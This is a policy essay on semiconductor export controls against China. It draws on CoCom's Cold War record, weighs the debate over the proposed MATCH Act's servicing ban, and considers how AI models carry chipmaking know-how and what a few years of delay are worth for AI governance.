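The longest record of such controls comes from the Cold War. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee that met in Paris from 1949 until its members dissolved it in 1994. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), Lind and Mastanduno use this record to judge how well today's controls on China are likely to work.

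CoCom at first restricted mainly products. In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon, argued that the United States should protect the "specific know-how" needed to design and manufacture them. The Pentagon then listed critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. Controls on know-how were closer to what mattered but much harder to limit. A customs officer can tell a military radar from a civilian one, but the skill of making good electronics serves both. The Bucy Report even favoured restricting ordinary computers, because using them would make Soviet society better prepared to exploit advanced technology.

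Officials' estimates of the American lead over the Soviet Union in the 1970s are hard to reconcile. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that the lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The Pentagon wanted stricter enforcement, so it had a reason to emphasise how much the Soviet Union had gained by theft.

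The Soviet Union certainly stole a lot of Western technology. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were collecting it. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained some 75% of the militarily significant Western items in the country's possession. Companies in allied countries also sold the Soviets restricted equipment. In 1987, American analysts discovered that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold them advanced milling machines, which Soviet shipyards used to make quieter submarine propellers.

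Imported machines and documents often failed to give Soviet workers lasting skill. British companies that sold chemical equipment to the Soviet Union had to rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning the valve three times anticlockwise. Lind and Mastanduno blame Soviet central planning more than CoCom export controls for Soviet dependence on foreign know-how. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and learning a new process could make them fall short.

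The committee lasted 45 years, but by Lind and Mastanduno's account it worked reasonably well mainly in the 1960s, when members agreed on a short list of goods. In the 1970s, governments asked for thousands of exceptions a year. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that chokepoints work best in the short term, before the target adapts. They expect China to adapt better because its companies compete, sell abroad and absorb foreign technology well.

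The comparison may be too pessimistic about EUV. The Soviet Union could buy milling machines from several countries because several companies made them, but only ASML sells EUV machines, and it knows where each one is. No Soviet case closely parallels this. Lind and Mastanduno's warning fits AI chips better, because they are small enough to smuggle in a shoebox.

### Did the controls help China?

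Researchers disagree about what the present controls have achieved. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have mainly sped up China's replacement of foreign suppliers. Before the controls, Chinese companies sold 10–15% of the chipmaking equipment that Chinese fabs bought. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and they now supply about 40% of the etching and film deposition equipment.

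Beijing had been trying since 2014 to get Chinese fabs to buy Chinese machines, with an estimated $150 billion of public money so far, but the fabs preferred foreign machines because they were better. CSIS argues that the threat of losing access to those machines persuaded the fabs to switch. Chinese toolmakers are therefore getting some of the practice they had lacked.

Chinese toolmakers' share can rise even if their machines haven't improved. Suppose fabs buy $85 million of foreign equipment and $15 million of Chinese equipment. If a ban removes $40 million of the foreign purchases and nothing replaces them, the Chinese share rises from 15% to 25%, even though Chinese toolmakers sell nothing extra. This effect can't explain the whole increase. CSIS also reports that many American toolmakers were still selling more in China than before, so Chinese sales must have grown faster.

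Fedasiuk and Torres judge the controls more favourably, at least where they are complete, as they are for EUV. Controls on immersion DUV machines leaked because they depended on each machine's performance, the buyer and the buyer's declared purpose. The Netherlands also did not close some of the gaps until September 2024, which gave Chinese fabs about two years to stockpile equipment.

Huawei's recent output is an imperfect measure of that delay's effect. The company reportedly shipped 800,000 AI processors in 2025, but TSMC had made most of the silicon in them before sanctions took effect. As this silicon runs out, Huawei's output will depend much more on SMIC's stockpiled immersion machines, so 2026 is a better test of how useful those machines are.

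The two findings are compatible. CSIS mostly measures who supplies China's fabs, including those that make older chips, while AEI measures how many advanced chips those fabs can produce. The policy disagreement is about the effects of tighter controls. If Chinese toolmakers need another decade to match ASML's immersion machines, a ban now could hold back Chinese AI chips for years. If they need only three years, a ban would mainly give them customers.

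### The MATCH Act

Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States to restrict lithography machines according to what they can physically do, such as how precisely they align layers, and to refuse licences for the whole of China by default. They also want allied governments to stop ASML from servicing machines that can make advanced chips. Gilli and colleagues' analysis of EUV supports the servicing ban more than the other two proposals. If the hardest part of copying a machine is learning to integrate and maintain it, restricting help and training could protect the chokepoint even after a machine has got past export controls.

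The MATCH Act, or *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), includes much of this. Members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and a companion bill in the Senate has the same policy of refusing licences for servicing. The House version would cover all immersion DUV machines, whatever their precision. It defines servicing broadly, to include remote troubleshooting and software updates. The definition also covers training and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance", which would in effect ban teaching.

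The ban would apply to Chinese toolmakers as well as advanced fabs, so it could cut off many of the Japanese parts that Aishengna needs for its immersion machines. Foreign-owned fabs already operating in China would be exempt.

If allied governments missed the 150-day deadline, which Washington could extend once by 90 days, Washington would impose its own rules on their companies. The legal basis would be the American technology inside the companies' products. The House version of the act, as introduced, would expire after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the act as carving the controls into stone. If Congress passed that version in 2027, it would lapse in 2032, the earliest year in which the AI Futures Project expects Chinese immersion machines to be making 7 nm chips at scale.

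Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), but the Dutch government's main objection is about sovereignty. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) quotes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as saying, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it." Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own companies to protect, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

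The act's supporters and critics both point to 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the order, and Reagan withdrew it within months. ChinaTalk thinks a repeat is unlikely, because the Netherlands and Japan have negotiated with Washington for years and already accept some American jurisdiction over chip technology. It also expected the act to rank low among the allies' complaints, but the response in Brussels suggests it underestimated their objections.

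On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the act too broad in its current form. He thought it might miss that year's defence bill and have to wait until 2027, but he still expected enough support in Congress for further restrictions on China.

### When a model is the expert

All these rules were written for know-how that travels with a person, a document or a service. An AI model can resemble any of the three, because it answers questions as a colleague would, it is a file that someone can copy, and its developer usually sells access to it as a service. If ASML ran a diagnostic model on its own computers and a Chinese fab sent it machine data, the answers would probably count as remote servicing under the MATCH Act. The act would not apply to a similar model that a Chinese company built from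 Chinese data.

The US government has tried using export controls on AI models. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The episode shows that a government can cut off access to a hosted model, which it can't do with an engineer's memory. ChinaTalk lists the loss of access among the allies' grievances against Washington, so such orders also strain relations with allies.

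How much a government can control depends on where the expertise is:

| Form of the expertise | Who can restrict it | How a rival might still obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| A general model that its developer hosts | The developer and its government | Use a front company, or train another model on its answers |
| A model with openly published weights | Nobody, once it is public | Download it |
| A private model trained on a chipmaker's records | The chipmaker, with help from trade-secret and export law | Steal the file or recruit an insider |

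Restricting access to general AI models would do little to protect a chip chokepoint. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American ones. If a new American model could help engineers tune a lithography machine, blocking China's access might delay it by months, while developing the machine itself may take China another decade. The block would matter more if the leading laboratories' unreleased models were much further ahead, or if AI began to improve so quickly that a few months made a large difference.

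General models also lack much of the relevant knowledge. ChinaTalk's writer asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to analyse the MATCH Act. The model covered the main arguments well, but it could not find through web searches what the writer had learned about how servicing works from people in government and industry. This is a single informal test, but it supports Collins and Thorne's point that models lack access to what experts tell each other in private.

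The private models are the most worth protecting. A model trained on ASML's service records would probably count as controlled technology under existing law, since it would contain information needed to maintain controlled machines. The legal status of its answers would be harder to determine. If a Chinese employee in California asked it a question, each reply might be a deemed export, and the employer would have to make the model check who was asking. AI-assisted hacking, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says rose markedly in autumn 2026, makes all recorded know-how harder to protect.

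### What a few years are worth

A chokepoint that will eventually fail can still be useful to AI governance if the important decisions are made before it fails. Suppose AI speeds up China's work enough that it reaches large-scale EUV production in 2034 instead of 2038. If very powerful AI arrives before 2034, the chokepoint will have limited China's chip supply throughout the most important period. If it arrives in 2036, the four lost years matter a great deal, because China will already have reached large-scale EUV production.

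The argument for gaining time is that a country with a comfortable lead can be more careful. If American developers were two years ahead, they could spend six months testing a dangerous system and still be first, but with a two-month lead they would find this much harder to justify. Concentrated supply also makes agreements easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips more easily when a few known factories make nearly all of them. But the delay does nothing for safety if the leader uses the extra time only to build more powerful systems.

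Governments can also use chokepoints as bargaining chips. In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese critical minerals. The exchange showed that the US would trade away some controls and that China has chokepoints of its own. Lind and Mastanduno see such deals as a weakness, because controls that a government trades away no longer limit the rival's military. ChinaTalk sees an advantage in a law that the president can't bargain away, since it sets a minimum for any negotiation. Such a law would also prevent Washington from offering China access to machines in exchange for limits on AI.

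Critics argue that delay obtained in this way makes the rivalry worse, because a government that has lost access to chips will build its own industry to avoid losing it again, and may see offers of joint safety rules as another attempt to hold it back. CSIS describes behaviour that fits this argument. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200, Beijing encouraged companies to avoid it unless they had no alternative. Chinese telecom operators have reportedly been under orders since 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

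The objection is strong, but it applies more to imposing the first controls than to keeping them. China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, and its reaction to the H200 suggests that lifting the restrictions would not restore its old dependence. New controls could still make matters worse, particularly a servicing ban that damaged fabs China has already paid for. Khan's idea of conditional chip sales is still possible, but less attractive to Beijing each year that Chinese fabs improve.
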